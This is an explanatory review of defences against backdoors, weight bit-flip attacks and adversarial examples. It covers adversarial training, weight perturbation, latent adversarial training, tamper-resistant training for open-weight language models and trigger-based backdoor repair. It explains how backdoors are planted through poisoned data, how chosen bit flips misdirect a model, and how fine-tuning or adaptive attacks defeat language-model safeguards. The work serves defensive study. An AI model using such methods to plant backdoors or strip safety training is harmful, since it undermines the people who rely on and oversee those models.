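# Defences against backdoors, weight attacks and adversarial examples: shared mechanisms, differences and combined protection

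## Three kinds of attack and the stages at which a defender can act

Adversarial machine learning studies how models behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Much of its work on classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, deals with three kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly at prediction time so that an unaltered model gets it wrong. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model, which acts normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A weight attack changes the stored numbers that make up a finished model, sometimes by only a few bits in memory.

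Researchers have mostly studied these attacks one at a time and developed separate defences for each. Yet the defences often rest on the same few ideas, such as training a model against the worst change an attacker could make, or adding random noise so that small changes lose their effect. This raises the question of whether one defence, or a combination, could protect a model against all three attacks, and whether defending against one leaves the model more exposed to the others. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

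### A classifier and its parts

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. The label depends on the classifier's weights, a long list of numbers denoted θ. A classifier with weights θ gives x the label f_θ(x).

To train a model, the trainer picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y, and adjusts the weights θ until the average loss over the training data is small. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, so the trainer lowers the loss by taking small steps in the opposite direction. Attackers can take the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights to find which small changes to a photograph would raise the loss most.

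A classifier with two weights, 2 and −1, can illustrate all three attacks. It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (1, 1) scores 1, so the classifier correctly puts it in class A. The attacker wants the classifier to put it in class B.

### Changing the input, the weights or the training

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote the three attacks as one optimisation problem. Let x′ be a changed input, θ′ changed weights and y′ the label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the x′ and θ′ that minimise

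S(x, x′; θ, θ′) + C(x, y; θ, θ′) + I(x′, y′; θ, θ′).

S measures how conspicuous the change is. C is the loss on ordinary inputs, where the model should stay correct to avoid suspicion. I is the loss against the attacker's label on the attacked input, and it is small when the attack works. For an adversarial example, θ′ drops out because the model doesn't change. For a backdoor, the original θ drops out because the attacker doesn't need to start from a clean model. A weight attack involves both θ and θ′.

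Adversarial examples are the easiest of the three to try, because anyone who can submit an input can attempt one. The attacker adds a change δ to the input and keeps it within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the analysis allows, measured in a stated norm. A common choice is the maximum norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate, so the constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. In the small classifier with ε = 0.4, the worst change lowers x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.6, 1.4) and the score 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, which means class B. In general, the attacker can move a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.4 · 3 = 1.2. A photograph has many thousands of coordinates, so a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the score.

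A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient differs from point to point. The fast gradient sign method nevertheless takes a single step, moving every coordinate by ε in whichever direction helps the attacker. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Both methods need white-box access, which means knowing the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and has to adjust the input query by query. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on another model and hope that it works on the target. Wu and colleagues concluded from the published results that this works well when the two models have similar architectures and training data, and very poorly otherwise.

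A weight attack happens after training. An attacker who controls the model file before it goes into use can edit the weights directly. Once the model is running on a device, the attacker has to reach the memory, and the effect of flipping a bit there depends on how the computer stores numbers. Deployed models often keep each weight as a whole number multiplied by a fixed step. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* that in the usual format, two's complement, the top bit of a Q-bit number counts as −2^(Q−1) and the others as ordinary positive powers of two. With 8 bits and a step of 1/32, the weight 2 is stored as the integer 64, or 01000000 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64, so the weight becomes −2. The unchanged input (1, 1) now scores −2 − 1 = −3. Flipping the lowest bit would have changed the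 weight by only 1/32.

The owner would soon notice that flip, because it changes the score of every input whose first coordinate is not zero. To avoid this, Bai and colleagues search for at most k flips that send one chosen input to the wrong class while keeping the loss low on a sample of other inputs. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 8-bit weights and the ImageNet collection of photographs, the attack succeeded every time. It used 7.37 flips on average and lowered accuracy on the other inputs by 0.09%. A second version also adds a trigger to the input, so it belongs to two families of attack. It succeeded 95.63% of the time with 3.4 flips on average.

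Those numbers are for an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and their location in memory, has some clean inputs and can flip any bit. Flipping bits requires a physical technique such as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. In the January 2024 revision of their survey, Wu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no successful weight attack on a system in real use, and attributed this to the special equipment and hardware knowledge such an attack requires. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, still lists physical access, or the ability to run code on the same machine, as a condition for causing hardware faults.

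Backdoor attacks start earlier, usually when the attacker poisons the training data by altering or inserting examples. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, illustrate this with images that have a black square in the bottom right corner and the label 0. A model trained on a mixture of these and clean images becomes infected, so it classifies clean images correctly but outputs 0 when the square appears. Attackers who control the training procedure can plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. One attack in the survey by Wu and colleagues changes only the order of the training examples.

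Suppose the inputs to the small classifier have a third coordinate, which is zero in every clean input. The attacker adds training examples that have a 1 there and the label B. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the matching coordinate, so only the poisoned examples determine the third weight. If that weight ends up at −5, the clean input (1, 1, 0) still scores 1, while (1, 1, 1) scores −4. Every clean input scores the same as before, so no accuracy test on clean data can reveal the backdoor.

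At prediction time, a backdoor trigger can look much like an adversarial example, especially a universal perturbation, which is a single change that fools a model on many different inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two attacks seem the same at this stage, but distinguish them by what the attacker does and when. A backdoor attacker must interfere with training, but then already knows the trigger and can apply it instantly. An attacker using an adversarial example does not interfere with training, but must compute the change from the model's outputs or gradients, which takes time. Adversarial examples also differ from backdoors in that they exploit a weakness nobody planted.

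### What the defender holds at each stage

The attacks happen at different times, so defenders can also act at different times. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) divides the life of a model into five stages and sorts the defences by stage. The journal version, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, came out in September 2025.

| Stage | What the defender holds | What the defender can do |
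|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The training data and the choice of architecture | Find and remove poisoned examples; choose an architecture that resists adversarial examples |
| Training | The loss, the optimisation algorithm and the training procedure | Train on adversarial examples; keep poisoned examples from taking effect |
| Post-training | A finished model that may contain a backdoor, sometimes with a small clean dataset | Test for a backdoor, identify its target label, remove it |
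| Deployment | A model with quantised (whole-number) weights on a device | Make the model tolerate bit flips; check the weights against a stored fingerprint |
| Inference | The incoming inputs | Reject suspicious inputs or clean them; answer with some randomness |

"Pre-training" here means before any training begins, whereas in work on language models it means the first and longest phase of training.

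In the small classifier, the stages at which a defender can detect an attack depend on the kind of attack. The adversarial example leaves no trace until the input (0.6, 1.4) arrives, so a defender who prepares in advance must do so without having seen it. A defender can easily catch the bit flip by comparing the stored −64 with a saved copy of the original 64, but not by inspecting inputs, since the input is still (1, 1). *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* makes the same point about latency attacks: when the attacker has tampered with the weights, input-side defences find nothing odd in the input. The backdoor gives a defender the most chances to act, because it appears in the training data as a third coordinate that should be zero, in the finished model as a large weight, and at prediction time as a 1 in the incoming input. In a real network, no single weight stands out like that,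 and much of the research on backdoors looks for some other sign.

A defender can act at a different stage from the attacker. The five-stage scheme puts defences against weight attacks under deployment only. But Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger networks and certain training strategies also make a model harder to damage by bit flips, and developers choose both long before deployment.

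Few defenders can act at all five stages. Li and colleagues describe three common situations. A user who downloads a dataset from a third party still controls everything else and can clean the data. A user who sends data to an outside platform for training loses control of the training run but can repair the model that comes back. A user who adopts a third party's finished model can modify it if the files are included, but with access only through an interface, the user can act only on the inputs. The attacker's power increases from the first situation to the last, while the defender's decreases. A defence that works in the last situation also works in the first, which is a reason to value methods that need little access, even when they perform somewhat worse. Federated learning is an intermediate case, in which many participants train on private data and send their updates to a central server,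 where the defender sees the updates but none of the data.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Three measures recur throughout this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under a specified adversarial attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. Robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because the model can give a wrong label other than the one the attacker wants, such as calling a cat a fox when the attacker wants it classified as a dog. A defence can therefore reduce a backdoor's success rate to zero while the model still misclassifies many triggered inputs.

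These figures mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much. The amount of change is measured by a norm for adversarial examples, by the number of flipped bits for weight attacks, and by the poisoning rate (the fraction of the training data altered) for backdoors. These measures cannot be converted into one another, so a robust accuracy under one attack and a success rate under another do not show which attack is more dangerous. Wu and colleagues add that the usual evaluation metrics leave out the time and computation that a defence needs.

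A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing with an adaptive attack, which the tester builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change their method, the tester has to adapt the attack to the new version. The paper also recommends running many attacks and counting an image as safe only if none of them succeeds on it. For example, suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 images, and no image falls to both. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, whereas the image-by-image count gives 40%.

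*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned this advice into a checklist, which also requires clean accuracy and includes checks on the attack itself. For example, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the perturbation budget is very large, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. If it does not, the attack is probably broken. Weak tests remain common. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most with a success rate above 90%, although most of the defences had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

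### The case for studying the defences together

An adaptive attack tests a defence thoroughly within one threat model but reveals nothing about attacks outside it. This limitation is central to the argument of the defence survey by Wu and colleagues. They observe that earlier surveys each covered one kind of attack and classified defences in their own way, which made it difficult to judge a system's overall robustness. A claim of robustness may then be one-sided or even misleading. Their example is adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand adversarial examples but may do nothing against a backdoor introduced through poisoned data. The attack survey also recommends that researchers check whether a defence against one attack makes the others easier.

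Wu and colleagues call the interactions between defences at different stages "largely unexplored". They note that an attacker must implant a poisoning backdoor during training and activate it at inference, but most defences guard only one of these stages. They expect that a single model can be robust to different attacks, and call composite defences a promising direction. The studies they cite for this cover adversarial examples and backdoors but not weight attacks, so expecting robustness to all three is an extrapolation.

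In the journal version of the attack survey, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call isolated defences insufficient against coordinated attacks that span several stages. The preprint was more cautious and described a unified attack as difficult because the three kinds occur at different stages. There is reason to study the three together even without a coordinated attacker, because a system exposed to three separate attackers, each using one method, still needs protection against all three methods.

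Shared tests would help. The survey's project page, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, offers two benchmarks, BackdoorBench for backdoors and BlackboxBench for black-box adversarial examples, neither of which covers weight attacks.

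## Training against worst-case changes to inputs and weights

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Researchers have since applied the same procedure to a model's weights, the bits that store them and the model's internal activations.

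### The min-max objective

Instead of the average loss L(θ, x, y) on the original inputs, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimised the average loss after the worst change to each input within the budget ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the developer's, hence the name min-max training. In each training step, the developer takes a batch of images and shifts each one to a random starting point within its budget. Projected gradient descent then repeats the update

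x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any coordinate that has left the budget back to its edge. Finally, the developer computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the attacked images and updates the weights as usual.

The small classifier with weights (2, −1) should assign the input (1, 1) to class A. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score. The attack lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives (0.8, 1.2) and a score of 0.4. A training step on this input raises each weight in proportion to its coordinate, so the second weight rises more than the first. With a step size of 1, the weights become (2.32, −0.52). An ordinary step on the unattacked input would have raised both weights by 0.27, to (2.27, −0.73). The sum of the weights' absolute values, which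 determines how far an attacker can move the score, stays at 3 after the ordinary step but falls to 2.84 after the adversarial one.

The attacker's best move is easy to work out for a linear classifier, but the loss of a deep network has many peaks within the budget, and projected gradient descent could miss the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found peaks that lay far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. The justification for the weight update is weaker. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, the gradient at that maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

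Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this attack produces but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Training can also fail if the network is too small. Small networks trained against the stronger attack gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task by ordinary training.

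The larger networks did better. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the model had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a robust accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The same CIFAR-10 network had reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training. The MNIST model became much less accurate once changes exceeded 0.3, but it withstood fairly large changes measured by Euclidean distance.

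TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, uses separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness. It adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to β times the largest difference, within the budget, between the model's predictions for the clean and changed images. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The main leaderboard for these methods is RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models in July. The best CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-100 model had 75.13% and 44.78% at the same budget, and the best ImageNet model had 78.80% and 62.12% at 4/255. All three use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training.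 The newest entry also dates from 2024, so either progress there has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting.

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Adversarially trained networks were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the benchmark, in the cases where Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right.

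The models with the highest robust accuracy are large, and small ones score far lower. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with "fast" adversarial training, which uses an inner attack that needs much less computation. Such training can suddenly collapse. The underlying configuration collapsed half the time until the researchers added a safeguard, after which all four runs succeeded.

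### From input changes to weight changes

Inputs and weights have symmetrical roles in a linear score, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. As before, an attacker who can change each input coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. Similarly, an attacker who can change each weight by up to η can lower it by at most η times the sum of the |xᵢ|. For the small classifier and the input (1, 1), these maximum reductions are 3ε and 2η. Since the score is 1, the attacker needs ε above 1/3 or η above 1/2 to reach class B.

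Training breaks the symmetry between inputs and weights, because the developer can make the weights smaller but cannot control the inputs. Multiplying both weights by ten gives no useful protection, even though it raises the score to 10 while the damage from a weight change of a fixed size stays at 2η. Every decision remains the same, and a flipped top bit does ten times as much damage in the rescaled model.

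*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) therefore measures the change to each layer relative to the layer's own size. If v_l is the change to layer l and w_l its weights, the budget is ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖. The training objective is

min over w of max over v of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + δ, y) ].

Each image gets its own input perturbation δ, but all images in a batch share one weight perturbation v. The developer first attacks the images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, then takes one step to find a harmful v. The developer computes the gradient with v added to the weights, updates the model, and then removes v so that the next step starts from the unperturbed weights. Removing v addresses an objection in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), which calls min-max training on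 weights "not straightforward" because the minimization and maximization both act on the same parameters. The weight perturbation adds about 8% to the training time.

Adversarial weight perturbation is meant to improve robustness to adversarial examples. Adversarially trained models overfit. After 200 passes through the data, one small network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images. Perturbing the weights narrows this gap. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with an input budget of 8/255 and γ = 0.005, which let each layer's weights change by up to half a percent. The networks are WideResNets, which are wider versions of the standard ResNet.

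| Training method | Clean accuracy, without → with weight perturbation | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.07% → 85.57% | 52.60% → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 53.08% → 56.17% |
| RST, which adds unlabelled images | 89.69% → 88.25% | 59.53% → 60.05% |

Weight perturbation raised robust accuracy in every row, by half a point to three points. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that on a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, the method reached 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 54.10% and 25.16% on CIFAR-100. All these tests attacked the inputs and did not measure whether the networks also resist tampering with their weights.

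### Flat loss surfaces as a common cause

The protection that perturbing weights gives against attacks on inputs is usually explained by flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely alter the worst-case loss. The theoretical argument for adversarial weight perturbation bounds the average error of slightly randomised versions of the network on new attacked data. The bound adds together the worst-case training loss, the rise in that loss when the weights change at random, and a term that shrinks with more data. Training against the worst weight change v keeps the second of these small.

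Decent evidence supports the link. In the 200-pass training run, the surface was flat while training and test robustness were close, and it steepened as the gap between them grew. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found the same correlation using flatness measures that rescaling the weights cannot distort. The label-softening method in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also produced a flatter surface than ordinary adversarial training. The weight perturbation experiments go beyond correlation, because raising γ flattened the surface and shrank the gap between training and test robustness.

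A flat surface does not guarantee robustness. Among the methods compared in the 2020 paper, stopping training early gave the flattest surface but not the highest test robustness, because the model had not yet learned to withstand attacks on its training images. Setting γ too high had a similar effect. Random weight changes were much less useful than adversarial ones because they flattened the surface only when they were more than half the size of the weights, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

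A flat loss surface limits the effect of small weight changes, but it does not necessarily protect against weight attacks, because a bit flip can be a large change. Flipping the top bit of a stored weight moves it by half the range of values that the layer can represent, far more than the half a percent in the table above.

### Training against flipped bits

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained models directly on bit flips. They wanted the models to withstand both the random flips caused by running a chip at low voltage to save energy and the flips an attacker might choose.

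In their random version, the developer flips each stored bit with probability p, computes one gradient with the intact weights and one with the damaged weights, and uses both to update the intact ones. The adversarial version replaces the random flips with the most harmful set of at most k flips, no more than one per weight:

min over w of the average of [ max over at most k flips of L(flipped w, x, y) ].

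Bit flips are discrete, so the inner attack cannot simply follow a gradient. It first changes the weights freely to raise the loss, then keeps only the k weights that changed most and flips the most significant bit that changed in each.

Both versions also clip the weights, keeping each one within a narrow range. Clipping helps because the loss rewards confident answers, and a network with small weights can be confident only if many weights contribute to each answer, so no single weight matters much. Shrinking the weights without this pressure from the loss would not help, for the same reason that multiplying them by ten does not. Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped model to be less confident, which raised its error rate under random flips of 1% of the bits from 13.08% to 29.40%.

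The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights. Each figure is the worst result over 80 runs of the attack, which had full access to the model. Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful number format only | 95.11% | 8.82% | 8.82% | 8.82% |
| Plus weight clipping | 94.66% | 79.52% | 39.24% | 16.07% |
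| Plus clipping and random flips (2% of bits) | 94.58% | 85.34% | 66.14% | 19.64% |
| Plus clipping and adversarial flips (k = 160) | 94.46% | 84.80% | 73.78% | 22.57% |

Clean accuracy falls by well under one point, far less than with adversarial training on inputs. Against 160 flips, training on random flips does slightly better than training on adversarial ones. This is surprising because training on random input noise generally gives little protection against adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues attribute the result to the number of random flips. Flipping 2% of the bits changes about 880,000 of them, whereas the attacker can flip at most 640.

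Training on adversarial flips gains an advantage over training on random flips at 320 flips, twice its training budget, but at four times the budget every model in the table is close to useless. The advantage also varies with the data. On MNIST at 240 flips, a model trained on adversarial flips aimed at random target labels had an accuracy of 68.77%, compared with 18.84% for one trained on random flips. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, even the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to 2.27% at the same number of flips.

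These attacks are designed to ruin accuracy on the whole test set. The attack by Bai and colleagues targets a single image and hardly changes the average loss, so the training objective does little to protect the model against it.

Training with weight flips also gave little protection against input flips. When 0.5% of the input bits were flipped at random, a model trained only with weight clipping had an error rate of 22.8%, and adding weight flips to the training lowered it only to 22.4%. Including input flips in the training lowered it to 9.1%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 4.62% to 5.50%.

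### Changing inputs and weights together

An attacker who can change both has an extra term to exploit. If δᵢ and υᵢ are the changes to the input and the weights, the new linear score is

Σwᵢxᵢ + Σwᵢδᵢ + Συᵢxᵢ + Συᵢδᵢ.

The second and third sums are the separate attacks, and the last is their interaction. When the attacker makes the worst change to both inputs and weights, the interaction adds εη to the score for every coordinate where wᵢ and xᵢ have the same sign, which works against the attacker, and subtracts εη wherever they have opposite signs. In the small classifier, the interaction terms for the two coordinates cancel out. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.25, the input change alone leaves a score of 0.4 and the weight change alone leaves 0.5. Together they turn the weights into (1.75, −1.25) and the input into (0.8, 1.2), for a score of −0.1, so a model can withstand each attack separately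 and still fail when they are combined.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounded the damage such joint attacks can do to networks with several layers. Their bound also has an interaction term, but it ignores signs, so the term always increases the bound by its full size. The bound grows with the product of the layers' norms, because each layer can amplify the errors it receives. They added the bound to the training loss as a penalty so that the network would learn weights that amplify errors less.

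Tsai and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a small four-layer network, attacking pixels and weights simultaneously for 100 steps. Adversarial training on inputs alone, with ε = 0.09, produced a model that was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary one. Training against weight changes alone gave only slightly better robustness to input changes. The best model combined adversarial training on inputs with a penalty for sensitivity to weights. They scored each model by its accuracy over a range of input and weight budgets, and this combination scored about 24% higher than adversarial training alone.

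The result is evidence against flatness as a single common cause, because a loss that is flat with respect to the input can be steeper with respect to the weights. However, it comes from one very small network, and the weight changes were small shifts to every weight rather than bit flips.

### Changing the values inside the network

A network computes intermediate values, called hidden activations, between its input and output. Attacks on the input or the early weights can only affect the output by changing these activations. If each input changes by at most ε, the activation of a first-layer unit changes by at most ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights. If each of the unit's weights changes by at most η, its activation changes by at most η times the sum of the absolute inputs. In principle, a model that tolerated all hidden changes of that size would withstand either attack, but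 not an attack on the later weights.

Latent adversarial training makes the inner attack act on these hidden values. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part f and a second part g and trained with

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

Researchers who train against changes to a model's hidden values don't expect an attacker to reach those values. They hope that failures which are hard to trigger through the input are easier to trigger by changing the hidden values directly. This is especially appealing for language models, because their inputs are discrete tokens that an attacker cannot change by small amounts. The drawback is that these changes may also create hidden states that no real input could produce, so the model is trained against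 threats that don't exist.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then trained it further on clean images without the triggers. During this further training, they applied worst-case changes to the input (input training), worst-case changes to a late hidden layer (latent training) or random hidden changes. They tested the models on the eight triggers and on 18 kinds of adversarial attack not used in training. For each method, they plotted the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy across many limits on the size of the changes, and compared the areas under the curves. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training did for the unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of an image.

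With a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage shrank to about 1% for both human-written attacks and backdoors. Training on input changes made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. In a chat model, some configurations of input and latent training strengthened the planted backdoors. Latent training can therefore help a model withstand a wider range of attacks, but it doesn't do so reliably.

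All of these attacks simply raise the loss. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method by choosing changes to a language model's hidden activations that push it towards particular harmful behaviours. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) calls this version targeted latent adversarial training. It requires the developer to know which behaviour to prevent, but not which prompt would cause it.

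### Training against later fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a language model's weights can fine-tune it, which changes the weights much more than a few bit flips do. Casper and colleagues cite earlier findings that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed.

Tamper-resistant training uses simulated fine-tuning as its inner step. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulate an attacker's fine-tuning run during training and adjust the original weights so that the run fails, while a second loss term preserves ordinary performance. The attacker may move the weights any distance, so the budget is set by the amount of data and the number of training steps. The possible attacks are hard to cover in advance because fine-tuning also involves choices such as the learning rate and the order of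 the examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning set-ups only modestly different from the simulated ones could defeat the protection.

### Choosing the perturbation set

Every version of min-max training requires the developer to specify a set of possible changes before training begins, and the defence covers only attacks within that set. If the worst-case loss over the set is small, no attack in it can succeed on the training examples. This guarantee depends on the inner search finding the true maximum, which it rarely does in a deep network. The guarantee also does not extend to new data.

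A backdoor trigger can easily fall outside the set of changes a model is trained against. A black square in the corner of a photograph changes some pixels by far more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, so a model that resists every change within that limit can still respond to the square. Some methods for repairing backdoored models use the same min-max objective with a set chosen to include likely triggers.

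Enlarging the set of training changes to cover every threat is not practical either. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on random bit flips in its weights, inputs and hidden values together, its error on clean images was 9.16%, about twice the 4.62% of the network trained on weight flips alone. Those flips were random and occurred at low rates, a much milder threat than an attacker who chooses the most damaging ones.

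## Removing backdoors by searching for adversarial perturbations

A user who downloads a trained model may suspect a backdoor without knowing its trigger or target label. An adversarial attack on the model can help, because the input changes that fool a backdoored model tend to resemble the trigger. Training the model to resist those changes then weakens the backdoor. Several repair methods use this approach, and one also aims to make the model robust to adversarial examples.

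### Why an adversarial attack leads to the trigger

With its backdoor, the small classifier has the weights (2, −1, −5) and gives the clean input (1, 1, 0) a score of 1, which means class A. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.4 moves the input to (0.6, 1.4, 0.4). The score falls by 0.4 · (2 + 1 + 5) = 3.2, to −2.2. The third coordinate, which is the trigger, accounts for 2.0 of that fall. The attacker knows nothing about the trigger and only follows the gradient, which is largest in that coordinate because the backdoor left a large weight there. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change instead, the best change is proportional to the weights, and its component along the trigger coordinate is 91% of its length.

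The attacked input can also help repair the classifier. Training on clean inputs never changes the third weight, but the attacked input has 0.4 in the third coordinate, so a training step with the correct label, A, moves that weight towards zero. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, the weight rises from −5 to −4.64. The same step changes the other two weights from (2, −1) to (2.54, 0.26), although the backdoor did not involve them. Such changes are one reason why repairs reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

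Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the same effect in deep networks. They used five backdoor attacks that recur throughout this research:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image.
- Blend mixes a fixed picture faintly into the whole image.
- SIG adds a wave pattern, and poisons only images that already belong to the target class.
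- The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly.

One experiment used an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean model, each of the nine wrong classes received about 11% of the adversarial examples. On models with a WaNet backdoor, at least 40% of the adversarial examples received the backdoor's target label. Adversarial examples also favoured the target label with other backdoors and datasets.

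In a follow-up, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found the drift with more than one attack algorithm and norm. They also compared features, meaning the output of the network's last convolutional layer. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, an infected model's adversarial examples were on average 0.90 away from the triggered images and 2.64 away from adversarial examples made on a clean model. With the other four backdoors, they were about twice as close to the triggered images as to the clean model's adversarial examples. The gap was sometimes much smaller on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, where the distances for BadNets were 0.87 and 1.18.

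Both papers' tentative explanation is that training on poisoned data creates "backdoor neurons" that respond to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack activates these neurons because they strongly influence the output. *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) reports that adversarial and triggered images are similar in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The attacker pairs triggered images with captions that mention the target, such as a child playing basketball.

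For linear classifiers the connection has a proof. Suppose that the trigger adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training examples, that there are K classes, and that the classifier separates the clean examples with a margin τ. Let r be the adversarial perturbation and r_P its component along P. Then, under further conditions on the margin and the perturbation budget,

|r_P| / |r| ≥ ka / √(k²a² + (a + c)²),

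where k = √2 − 1, a = ℓ|P|² and c = √2K/(e^τ + K). More poisoned examples or a stronger trigger increase a, and a wider margin shrinks c. Both changes raise the bound, but it can never exceed k/√(k² + 1), which is about 0.38. A perturbation that only just meets the bound could still point 67 degrees away from the trigger. Mu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, which is more than it proves. Even so, 0.38 is far above chance, since a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a component of about 0.02.

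### Reconstructing the trigger

An adversarial attack normally finds a separate change for each image, whereas most triggers work on every image. Trigger inversion therefore searches for one pattern that sends many images to the same label. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse (2019), assumes that the trigger overwrites some pixels and leaves the rest alone:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t.

Here t is the pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each label, the defender searches for the m and t that make the model classify clean images as that label while keeping the mask small.

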